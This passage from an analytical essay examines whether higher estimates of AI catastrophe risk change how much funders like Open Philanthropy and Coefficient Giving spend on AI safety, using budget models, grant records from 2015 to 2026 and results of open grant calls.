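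The difference is even greater for a funder who could remove the ceiling completely. Removing it would be worth $10.8 million a year at 5%, where the funder would then spend $150 million, and $129.6 million a year at 10%, where the funder would spend $300 million.

This also changes the value of learning the true risk. Suppose the funder who thinks the risk is either 2% or 8% could remove the ceiling at once by spending $20 million on recruitment. At the average estimate of 5%, the funder would not spend the money, because removing the ceiling would bring a benefit of only $10.8 million. If the funder learned that the risk was 8%, it would spend the money and be $50.1 million better off after paying for the recruitment. Learning the true risk is then worth $29.7 million, up from $4.7 million and slightly more than it was worth with no ceiling. Recruitment takes time, so a real funder would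 gain less than this, or gain it later. But a shortage of staff makes a risk estimate useless only if the funder treats the shortage as fixed, which Coefficient did not do in 2026.

### Whether the bar already contains a risk estimate

A funder that says it has run out of grantees above its bar has already used a risk estimate, even if nobody wrote it down. Whether a project clears the bar depends on how much good it does, which in the model is proportional to p. The funder may have run out because nobody else wants to do useful work, or because it thinks the danger is too small to justify paying the people who do.

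Whether the objection matters in practice depends on which projects fall just below the bar. The table compares two hypothetical lists, each with ten projects that cost $10 million apiece. It shows the good per dollar of each project when p is 5%, with the bar set at 1.

| | Above the bar | Below the bar | Spending at 2.5% | Spending at 5% | Spending at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded list | 3.0, 2.2, 1.6, 1.2, 1.1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 | $20M | $50M | $100M |
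| List with a gap | 3.0, 2.2, 1.6, 1.2, 1.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | $20M | $50M | $50M |

Doubling the estimated risk p from 5% to 10% doubles every project's score. On the crowded list, all five rejected projects then meet the funder's standard, and spending doubles. On the other list, the best rejected project rises only to 0.8, so spending doesn't change until p reaches 12.5%. At 5%, the two funders behave identically, and both could truthfully say they had funded every project that met their standard.

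Favaloro's remark about the shortage of technical grants concerned excellent ones, whereas a doubled risk estimate would matter most for the merely good ones.

A little evidence from the Long-Term Future Fund suggests that real lists are crowded, at least for small grants to individuals. *The grant decision boundary* describes projects that the fund narrowly rejected, and *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* gives invented but typical examples of grants that the fund would make at different levels of income.

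For larger grants, the best evidence comes from *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023). Open Philanthropy had ranked nearly all the grants it had made over 18 months to reduce catastrophic risks and to build the community that works on them. About 40% of the money was in the top four tiers, which Open Philanthropy would still fund under a new, higher bar. About 70% was in the top five, so a large share, roughly 30%, was in the fifth tier, close to the cut-off, which Open Philanthropy would now fund only under certain conditions. But the tiers show only the order of the grants, and a fifth-tier grant might do nearly as much good per dollar as a fourth-tier one, or only half as much.

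### Bars that cancel the estimate out

Karnofsky's account of how Open Philanthropy chose the cut-off is a problem for the objection. Team leaders ranked grants by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. Open Philanthropy then worked out how much it could spend each year if its capital for this work had to last 20 to 50 years. Finally, it chose the tiers it could afford at a sensible rate of spending.

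Suppose the funder fixes its AI budget at B and lowers its bar until it has spent exactly that amount. The bar is then the good done by the last dollar, p · A · B^(−η), where p is the probability of catastrophe. If p doubles, every project becomes twice as valuable, so the bar doubles too. The funder still makes the same grants and spends B, so it doesn't need to estimate p to choose them.

Karnofsky thought a funder would ideally estimate the value per dollar of each grant and make every grant that beat the worst one it ever expected to make. He had seen several attempts at this and had tried it himself, but the results never persuaded him to depart from his informal judgement. He preferred that staff spend their time finding and judging grants.

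The cancellation was incomplete because Open Philanthropy ranked AI projects alongside projects to prevent pandemics, so a higher estimate of AI risk could have moved money from pandemic prevention to AI. Karnofsky also assumed that between 30% and 50% of all Open Philanthropy's money would go to this group of causes, and he mentioned a longer project to reconsider that split, where a new risk estimate could have changed the group's total. A new estimate could have had much less effect within the year's budget, for a reason unrelated to any shortage of grantees.

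The estimated risk can also cancel out when funders set a price for risk reduction. In older work published as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), a forecaster divided all the money available for reducing existential risk by the total risk and got about $5.4 million per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). He suggested that funders should be eager to pay for any project that reduces risk at that price or less. If the estimated risk doubles, the same money has to remove twice as much risk, so the price falls to $2.7 million per basis point. But a project that removes a fixed share of the risk now removes twice as many basis points for the same money, so whether it meets the threshold doesn't change.

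If a funder's bar comes from outside the field and is fixed in advance, a higher estimated risk makes more AI projects worth funding. Open Philanthropy once valued preventing an existential catastrophe at $200 trillion, which NunoSempere interprets as the threshold for beating its work on global health.

### Risk removed per dollar

The model holds A constant as p changes. In practice, news that raises p may also change the share of the risk that money can remove.

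Suppose a funder believes that the risk is 5% and that $10 million of research would remove a fiftieth of it, or 0.1 percentage points. New experiments then show that AI systems are harder to control than the funder had thought. The funder's estimate of the risk rises to 10%, but $10 million now removes only a hundredth of it, which is still 0.1 percentage points, so the money does as much good as before. If the experiments had made the research look even less promising, the funder should spend less, even though its estimate of the risk had risen. But the estimate might instead rise because AI companies had stopped taking cheap precautions. Money spent on restoring those precautions could then remove an unusually large share of the risk.

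*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) represents part of this with an S-shaped curve. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. In the paper's model, the chance that AGI goes well depends on how much safety research the field has done and how much influence it has over AI developers. More of either helps little when failure or success is nearly certain, and helps most in between. On a curve of this type, the benefit of a little more preparation is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the risk of failure. Raising the risk from 5% to 10% increases that benefit by 89%, almost the doubling that the simple model assumes. Raising it from 50% to 90% reduces the benefit by 64%. Two people who both consider the risk serious may therefore disagree about whether more money would help.

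*High risk, low reward* gives a philosophical argument for the same caution. Suppose that each century of human existence has value v and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. Surviving this century is then worth v/r, counting this century and everything that may follow. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f times r, so its value is f times v, which doesn't depend on r. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%, because a higher risk in every century also means a shorter expected future.

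The result depends on the danger returning every century. If humanity will be much safer after a short dangerous period, a higher risk now does make reducing it more valuable. *High risk, low reward* argues that the evidence for such a period is weak. The result has less force for a funder who cares mainly about people already alive, since most of what those people would lose does not depend on the risk in later centuries.

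Estimates of the risk removed per dollar are also far less precise than estimates of the risk. NunoSempere guessed that the AI safety community had reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and combined this with ranges for its size, its costs and the length of its members' careers. His estimated cost ran from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk removed, a factor of nearly 700. Carlsmith's doubling of p is small by comparison. The editors at SoGive, the charity adviser that commissioned NunoSempere's work, doubted several of its inputs. A funder might learn more about how much to spend by studying what past grants achieved than by refining its estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

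### When a new estimate changes the total

All of this fits into one approximate formula. While the desired budget is below the ceiling, a small change in beliefs alters spending as follows:

% change in x ≈ (% change in p + % change in A − % change in λ) / η

Above the ceiling the change is zero. A new risk estimate therefore changes how much a funder spends on AI safety only if all of these hold:

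- The funder compares AI safety with something else, such as malaria nets or keeping the money for later, so that the bar does not rise in step with p.
- Under either the old estimate or the new one, the desired budget is below what the field and the funder's staff can handle.
- Some projects lie between the old cut-off and the new one.
- The reason for the new estimate does not lower the share of the risk that money can remove by enough to cancel the change.

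Earlier commitments can also delay a budget's response to a new estimate. Berger and Oehlsen reported that about 75% of the 2024 spending they projected for Open Philanthropy's own global health programmes came from budgets promised in earlier years. They expected the bar to affect spending mostly through decisions about whether to launch new programmes, and then gradually through annual budgets. If AI safety programmes worked similarly, a new estimate could take years to have its full effect even if it satisfied every condition.

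A donor who gives nothing to AI safety, unlike one at the ceiling, has to decide whether the risk is high enough to justify starting. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* makes a similar point about public spending. It argues that the United States government should do far more against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if the government counts only the interests of people now alive. According to the paper, its risk figures need not be accurate for this, because it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value. An estimate can be good enough to show whether the risk exceeds that value but still far too vague to guide a choice between a budget of $100 million and one of $150 million.

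### Jones's budget for a whole economy

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has worked out how the best level of spending varies with the risk for society as a whole. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, people divide their income between consumption and efforts to reduce a single risk of extinction, which they face once, at the end of a period of about ten years. At the best level of spending, the amount spent on safety divided by the amount consumed equals the product of three numbers:

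- the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%;
- the risk itself;
- the value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times the average person's annual consumption. Jones assumed a 1% risk and used 0.01 as a low guess for the effectiveness of spending. Multiplying 180 by these two figures gives 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of GDP could be justified even on cautious assumptions.

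In the main case of his full model, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

| Risk with no spending | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
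|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

Doubling the risk from 0.5% to 1% raises spending by 90%, and doubling it again to 2% raises spending by 47%. In the simple budget model, those increases correspond to an η of about 1.1 and 1.8. Returns diminish faster at the higher risk because society has already removed 80% of the risk that money can remove, and because each further cut in consumption hurts more.

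The table also shows that the budget is sensitive to the estimate when the estimated risk is low. Under Jones's approximate condition, the best budget is zero if the risk is below about 0.33%. Someone who raises their estimate from 0.1% to 0.5% should therefore go from spending nothing to spending a twelfth of GDP. A twofold disagreement matters less among people who already think the risk is 1% or more.

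Assumptions about how effective the spending is matter about as much as the risk. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk instead of half, the optimal amount would fall from 15.8% to 5.9% of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. With a risk between 0% and 2%, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was zero in a third of the simulations. Raising the upper limit of the risk to 10% multiplied the average risk by five but average spending by only about two and a half.

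Jones's model has no ceiling on spending, and this is the main obstacle to applying it to grants. Spending 15.8% of GDP would be more than $13,000 a year for each American. Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to provide roughly $1 billion in 2026, or about $3 for each American. A column in the Indian newspaper DT Next put actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. If researchers, companies and governments could use at most 1% of GDP well, spending would be 1% of GDP whether the risk was 0.5%, 1% or 2%, and the differences in the table would disappear.

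To make such sums seem less strange, Jones compared them with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He warned that the analogy has many limits. An important one here is that people gave up that output largely by staying at home, which required no trained specialists. An AI safety budget of the same size would have to fund people who mostly do not yet work on AI safety, or something other than research, such as delaying new AI systems.

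In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner reach a similarly large figure by another method. They calculate that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1%. They compare a world with risky AI to one where the payment makes AI certain to go well, so the figure measures the value of that certainty but doesn't estimate how much safety money can buy.

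### Cook and Corlouer's spending schedule

Jones asks how much society should spend, while Cook and Corlouer ask when funders should spend money they have already set aside for AI safety. They treat the funders as a single funder with about $4 billion. Each year, this single funder can pay for research, pay for influence over AI developers, or invest the money to spend later. The funder tries to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, without knowing when AGI will arrive.

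In Cook's model, doubling annual spending on research makes the stock of research grow 1.23 times as fast, and doubling spending on influence makes influence grow 1.15 times as fast. These figures come from exponents of 0.3 and 0.2, which correspond to an η of 0.7 and 0.8 in the budget model above. The good done by the next dollar therefore falls a little more slowly as spending grows than it does under Open Philanthropy's logarithmic assumption. Cook chose the exponents himself, and says he spent at least five minutes on each of his model's inputs and sometimes only five.

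In most cases, the results favoured spending between 5% and 35% of the funders' capital each year during the 2020s. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the funders were actually spending at most 3%. An earlier model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gave a best rate of no more than 5% even when AGI was expected soon, so the upper figures depend heavily on how the modeller sets up the problem.

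The overall level of risk has little effect on the best spending schedule in this model. Cook and Corlouer ask the user to imagine three kinds of world: one where AGI goes well whatever funders do, one where it goes badly whatever they do, and one where their money can make a difference. Only the third affects the best schedule. Giving more weight to the second raises the probability of catastrophe but doesn't change when the funders should spend. They have set the money aside for AI safety, so the risk estimate cancels out, as it does within a fixed annual budget.

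Within that third world, the difficulty of the problem changes the best rate of spending, but the direction depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. If AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2030, making the problem hard instead of easy raised the best rate from about 25% to 35% a year. If the even chance came only by 2050, the same change lowered it from about 15% to less than 10%. When the problem is hard, funders do best to spend quickly if little time is left, but if they have decades, they do better to save until they can afford enough research and influence to have a real effect.

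Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to calculate the value of better forecasts of when AGI will arrive, comparing a forecast centred on 2027 with one centred on 2039. A funder nearly certain of the wrong forecast could raise the chance of success by a relative 20% to 40% by switching to the right one and changing its spending to match. Shifts in confidence of less than ten percentage points brought little or no benefit, and even a move from 40% to 60% confidence in the early date hardly affected the spending schedule. These figures concern dates rather than the probability of catastrophe, but as in the examples above, a large correction can be valuable while a small one makes almost no difference.

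The model also has no ceiling on annual spending. Spending 35% of $4 billion a year would come to $1.4 billion, more than 17 times the $80 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in 2021. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that funders seemed to be short of both vetting capacity and projects that could grow while still bringing high returns. They suggested that grantmakers could start new projects and build vetting capacity so that later money would achieve more, but their equations held the rate of diminishing returns constant.

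## What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy published most of its AI safety grants in an online database, so anyone can check whether its spending followed its wealth, its staff numbers or the published risk estimates.

### Yearly totals

The longest series counts grants in the database category "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". This category covers technical research and policy but omits many training programmes, which another team at Open Philanthropy funded. The database also generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures. These donors supplied about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes.

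| Year | AI grants | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | about $31M a year on average | AI category, in 2020 dollars |
| 2022 | at least $72M | AI category |
| 2023 | about $46M | AI category |
| 2024 | about $64M | AI category |
| 2025 | $409M | Two funds that Coefficient now runs |
| 2026 | about $1B expected | All AI grants from Good Ventures |

*Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* fitted a straight line to the yearly totals, and the average for the early years comes from that line. The line rose by about $9 million a year but accounted for only 42% of the variation in the totals. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* also extended the line to 2025, where it reached $105 million, about a quarter of the actual figure. The 2022 figure is a sum of individual grants, and those for 2023 and 2024 come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. As a rough check, Open Philanthropy's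 web page for the AI programme gave a running total of more than $450 million in spring 2025, which is about what the yearly figures imply.

The 2025 figure comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a website where donors fund public proposals, and its bulletin tracks what each AI safety funder gives. The bulletin added $324 million from Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85 million from Coefficient's Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. These funds probably cover more than the old category did, which would explain part of the sixfold jump from 2024. The 2026 figure is Muehlhauser's forecast from May.

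Coefficient Giving has published a shorter series with a more consistent definition of what counts. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track for more than $1 billion that year, having committed $352 million in August alone. The series leaves out policy grants, so Coefficient's total for AI could be higher.

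Both series count a grant in the year the funder commits the money, even if the grantee will spend it over several years. For example, Coefficient recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Grantees' spending will therefore rise more slowly than the commitments.

### The fall in technical grants

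In autumn 2024 an outside analyst sorted Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants by subject and found that grants for work other than evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do, fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. At the time, the database listed $28 million of technical grants for the first ten months of 2024, 68% of it for evaluations. The analyst concluded that very few grants were directly aimed at making AI systems safe.

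An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that some approved grants had not yet reached the website, so the 2024 figure was too low. The staff member also defended evaluations, arguing that evidence of what a model can do may persuade people to pay for safeguards. Another commenter pointed out that the analysis left out field-building, much of which Open Philanthropy recorded elsewhere. In 2022, for instance, it filed a $2 million grant to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, under community growth. That category was about as large as the AI category that year, although much of it had little to do with AI.

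Later figures show that the analyst was right about the fall but overstated its size. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put technical safety grants for the whole of 2024 at $46 million. Open Philanthropy had said that roughly $25 million went to better benchmarks for AI agents, which are a kind of evaluation. That leaves about $21 million for everything else, which is twice the projection but a third of the 2022 level.

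If Coefficient's two figures for 2024 use the same definitions, technical research received $46 million of the $168 million, and the other $122 million went to security and field-building. Most of that $122 million probably went to field-building, because nobody at Open Philanthropy was clearly in charge of its work on AI information security at the time. A funder that thought trained researchers were scarce might well divide its money this way.

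### Less money and a higher bar

Open Philanthropy reported in early 2024 that its available assets had fallen by half over the previous couple of years and then recovered half of the loss, which left them about a quarter below their peak. The collapse of FTX had removed another large funder. By one estimate, FTX gave AI safety about $32 million between February and August 2022.

Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to long-term causes, including AI, and then raised its funding bar. In Karnofsky's ranking of past grants, 40% to 70% of the money would have met the higher bar. The same shares of the $62.1 million in technical AI grants for 2022 would be $25 million to $43 million. Technical AI grants for 2023 totaled $43.4 million, so the higher bar alone could explain almost all of that year's fall. However, Karnofsky's percentages covered all of Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic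 risks, and technical AI grants may have done better or worse than average.

Open Philanthropy expected its losses to affect global health more than catastrophic risks. It thought global health projects were more similar in cost-effectiveness and closer to the bar, so raising the bar slightly would exclude more of them. In the budget model's terms, it believed fewer of the AI projects on its list were close to the cut-off, which would also make AI spending less sensitive to a new risk estimate.

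The fall in 2024 is harder to attribute to a lack of money. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that it planned to review how it split funds between its portfolios. By early 2024 its assets had partly recovered and it planned to expand its work on catastrophic risks, although it kept the higher bar. Even so, technical grants other than evaluations again fell by about half.

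Open Philanthropy later said it had not expanded technical work sooner because it had difficulty hiring, including a failed search for a senior person from outside to run the programme, and because it was disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. The second reason is a judgement about how much good the money could do, which is the quantity A in the budget model. A funder can make that judgement and still think a catastrophe is very likely.

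### Dollars per grantmaker

Open Philanthropy grew from just over 100 staff to nearly 150 during 2024. By July 2026 it had about 180, according to that month's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and by November it had 217.

Across all causes, more staff did not immediately lead to more giving. In 2023 about 110 people directed more than $750 million, or roughly $7 million each. Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by more than 50% to just over $1 billion in 2025, so the 2024 total must have been around $700 million or less. That is under $5 million each for nearly 150 people. Some of the new staff worked in communications, operations or fundraising, and new grantmakers may need a year or more to find good projects.

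The data for AI are rougher:

| Staff counted | Grants | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, 2024: about one full-time grantmaker | $46M | $46M |
| AI grant staff, 2025: about 30 (counted in July 2026) | $409M | $14M |
| AI grant staff, 2026: 43 (counted in November) | $1B expected | $23M |
| The same, with a share of support staff: 75 | $1B expected | $13M |

The first row relies on a critic's count of one full-time grantmaker, who certainly had help from colleagues. If the count is about right, technical grants in 2024 were low even though each grantmaker gave out a lot of money, which is consistent with a staff shortage. Over the following year the technical team tripled and its grants rose to $157 million, 3.4 times the earlier figure, so dollars per person hardly changed.

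The 2025 row probably understates dollars per person, because Coefficient likely had fewer AI staff in 2025 than in July 2026. The two staff counts may also use different methods. The bulletin's count of people working on grants of all kinds rose from about 70 in July to 119 in November, more than hiring is likely to explain.

Coefficient's plans for 2026 are evidence against a fixed limit on what each grantmaker can handle. In a March letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because grantmakers had to choose between enlarging existing grantees and creating new ones. By May, Muehlhauser expected it to reach about $1 billion, more than double the 2025 figure. Coefficient had planned to hire about 70 people across the organisation in 2026, but few of them could have started and made large grants by then.

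Much of the increase came from larger grants. The grants the bulletin could find averaged $1.8 million in 2025 and $3.3 million in the first ten months of 2026. Most of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026.

### When the estimates moved

The grants did not follow the few published risk estimates with known dates. Open Philanthropy's technical grants fell in the two years after Carlsmith doubled his estimate in May 2022. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many leading AI researchers signed it. The statement included no probability, and technical grants fell that year too.

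The years after Carlsmith raised his risk estimate are the clearest period in the records when concern about AI rose while the funder's wealth fell, and grants fell too. His was one employee's personal estimate, so the budget would not be expected to double when it did.

The later increases followed changes in other beliefs. In early 2025 Coefficient's technical team concluded that a shortage of useful research directions was no longer the main constraint on the field, and that researchers now lacked money and talent. It published a detailed call for proposals, changed how it approved the resulting grants, and made more than 200 grants that year.

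Berger's views about timing also changed. He had worked mostly on global health and was initially sceptical that AI risk was as important, or as easy to reduce, as his colleagues thought. In March 2026 he wrote that people who expected powerful AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. Neither he nor the technical team published a new probability of catastrophe. In the budget model, the team's conclusion raises A, while shorter timelines are a reason to spend the money sooner.

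### Other funders

If a higher estimated risk were driving AI safety spending, most funders should have increased their giving at about the same time. Manifund lists the following amounts for 2025 and 2026, as of 1 November. Several overlap because some funders give to others on the list.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Guess; it has published no list of AI grants |
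| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target from a hiring page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Stated maximum, which includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | Target from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (guess) | $40M | Private communications |
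| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Guess |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Extrapolation from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | $10M | Guess from a pledge of €50M over 3–7 years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Extrapolation from ten months |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2M | $4M | Money left when the fund closed |

These funders together gave about $157 million in 2025 and expect to give about $850 million in 2026. Coefficient's share of the total would fall from 72% to 54%. But more than half of the $850 million is based on guesses or on targets from recruitment pages. The bulletin's July estimate for Longview was $350 million, which was double an apparent half-year total from Longview's website. By November the estimate was the $200 million target instead.

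The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a better test because it has published its results. Its yearly totals stayed between $33 million and $41 million from 2023 to 2025. In 2026 its main round recommended $63 million. Tallinn's part was $34.1 million, almost exactly what the fund had recommended for him in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from Moskovitz, who joined as a second donor and supplied $29 million. Twelve evaluators took part each year. The number of grants rose from 88 to 115, and the average grant grew by about 40%.

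Another donor's money was therefore enough to raise this fund's spending by more than 80% without adding evaluators. Tallinn's unchanged total also suggests that greater public concern about AI did not by itself raise every donor's budget, although he may give more through other routes.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. It still had about $3.7 million when it closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. Other funders were expanding rapidly, so a shortage of applicants or a fall in the estimated risk is unlikely to explain the drop.

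The number of staff a funder needs also varies widely. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 with about one full-time employee. Manifund's database lists its 2026 giving as $25 million rather than $40 million, but even that would be more per person than Coefficient moves. Longview Philanthropy (2025) went into 2026 with six AI grantmakers. If it meets its $200 million target without hiring more, each will move about $33 million. These figures do not measure how much good the grants do.

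### Which explanation fits each period

The slow growth from 2015 to 2021 fits a shortage of projects and of staff able to develop them. Money was available, since by one count AI safety received only about 12% of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had given away. A donor with a much higher risk estimate might have given AI safety a larger share, but Karnofsky's account of 2016 suggests that the staff would have had trouble spending it in the early years.

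The loss of wealth and the higher bar probably best explain the fall in 2023. For 2024, the failed search for a senior hire and the doubts about technical research are better explanations, since Open Philanthropy already planned to expand. The 2025 rise came after it had rebuilt the technical team and changed its mind about the research.

The 2026 rise has too many possible causes to separate. Coefficient described shorter timelines, quicker approvals and expected donations in September, and Good Ventures was also eager to give faster. According to the March letter, nearly every Coefficient fund had a higher budget for 2026, including those for causes other than AI. A change of mind about AI risk is unlikely to explain a bigger budget for farm animal welfare, so at least some of the growth probably came from the donor's readiness to spend.

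Grant totals alone cannot show whether the supply of good grantees or the estimated risk limits AI safety grantmaking. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more people worried about AI, more researchers trained to work on its safety, and funders hired more grantmakers. Coefficient's steadier series has only three yearly figures, so it will correlate with anything else that rose from 2024 to 2026. An increase from ten grants to twenty looks the same in a database whether the funder hired staff, received better applications or became more worried.

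Open Philanthropy's database lists only the grants it made, but the rejected proposals would be more informative about what limits grantmaking. If staff time is the limit, good applications should pile up unread. If money is the limit, staff should be turning down projects they have examined and liked. If the supply of good grantees is the limit, staff should be examining many projects and liking few.

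The public records are also missing some grants. Manifund could not find Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The Redwood grant and a $10 million grant for a mathematics institute were missing too. The three grants total at least $240 million, compared with $287 million for all the recorded grants for 2026.

Missing grants have already misled at least one analyst. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) compiled grants from several funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, and at first found that funding had declined steadily since 2022. Commenters then pointed to other funders' grants and to evidence that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. With the extra data, the author withdrew the claim of a decline. *Announcing Trace*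 describes a newer database, also from Manifund, that fills such gaps with estimates labeled as such. The estimates make the totals more complete but cannot show why a funder gave the money.

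## What open calls and sudden changes in funding show

An open call, in which a funder invites anyone to apply, shows how many people asked for money as well as who received it. A sudden gain or loss of funding shows what happens when the amount of money changes but the projects stay much the same. If many good projects are waiting for funding, a new offer of money should attract more of them than the funder can support. If few are waiting, the funder should have money left over.

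### The calls and their results

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, ran an early open call for AI safety research in 2015 with a $10 million gift from Elon Musk. About 300 teams applied, and roughly five months after the call opened, the institute awarded 37 of them a total of about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million because it thought the good proposals asked for more than the institute could pay. Yet in 2016 Karnofsky was worried about a lack of ready grants. The good proposals of 2015 could absorb a few million dollars, but there were too few of them for a funder of Open Philanthropy's size.

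The FTX Future Fund, which was financed by the FTX cryptocurrency exchange and had no connection with the Long-Term Future Fund, offered far more money. In February 2022 it planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give up to $1 billion (*Announcing the Future Fund*, 2022). It began with a three-week open call for applications, publishing a list of project ideas, keeping the application form short and advertising heavily on Twitter. It later offered a prize for arguments that would change its risk estimates.

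According to the Future Fund's June 2022 update, its open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and it funded 69 of them, or 4%, for about $27 million. Fifteen of the grants, worth $5 million, were for AI. The fund decided on most applications within about two weeks, although 12% took longer. *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* explains that two people read each application, and that two or more outside specialists also looked at most of the accepted applications.

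In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. By then new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had brought the total to £27 million. *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that an earlier institute programme, on protecting infrastructure and public services from AI risks, received over 300 applications and made 20 grants of up to £200,000.

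Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research had the most direct purpose. The *Request for Proposals* described it as "partly an experiment to inform us about the demand for funding". Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants first submitted 300 words on any of 21 research areas. Staff aimed to reply within two weeks, and to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

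| Call | Money on offer | Applications | Grants | Share funded | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $10M gift | about 300 | 37 | 12% | about $7M |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | no fixed sum | over 1,700 | 69 | 4% | about $27M |
| UK grants for AI resilience | up to £200,000 each | over 300 | 20 | under 7% | at most £4M |
| Open Philanthropy, technical, 2025 | about $40M | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |
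| Alignment Project, 2025 | £15M, later £27M | over 800 | 60 | about 7% | about £27M |
| Long-Term Future Fund, March 2022 to March 2023 | always open | 878 | 263 | 30% | $9.1M |

Open Philanthropy's call would have been the best test of demand from a funder with money to spare, but the figures for it are missing. The technical team's totals for 2025 cannot replace them, because they include renewals and other grants that did not come from the call. Limited staff time also affected the call. Open Philanthropy accepted late applications for three months after the April deadline, but it set a high bar for them and warned of slow replies, because most of the staff had moved on to later stages of the work.

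### Reading an acceptance rate

The Future Fund had more money to spare than any other funder in the table, but it accepted the smallest share of applications. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 30% and ran short of money a few months later. A low acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that good projects are going unfunded.

Much of the difference comes from who applies. Most of the Future Fund's applications had little to do with its goals, and staff could reject them quickly. Proposals that directly addressed its main interests were funded at a much higher rate than 4%. The fund also complained of vague plans and of applicants who forced an existing project to fit one of its themes.

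The fund's scores are more informative than its acceptance rate. First reviewers gave about 340 of the 1,700 applications (20%) at least six out of ten, which meant that they deserved fairly close consideration. The fund paid for 18% of these and turned down the other 280 or so. A shortage of money cannot have been the main reason, because the fund was far from the $1 billion it thought it could spend. It may have found on a closer look that most of the 280 were not good enough, or it may not have had time to become confident in them. Staff spent much of their time debating borderline cases, and the call took about twice as long as they had hoped.

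The Alignment Project is better evidence that good proposals were waiting for funding. Its 60 grants averaged about £450,000, so the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 grants of that size. The extra £12 million paid for about 27 more, so reviewers found at least that many more proposals they were willing to support. They may have lowered their standards as the budget nearly doubled, and it is too early to judge the research.

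Those researchers may not be able to rely on the same source again. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, it said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. The institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

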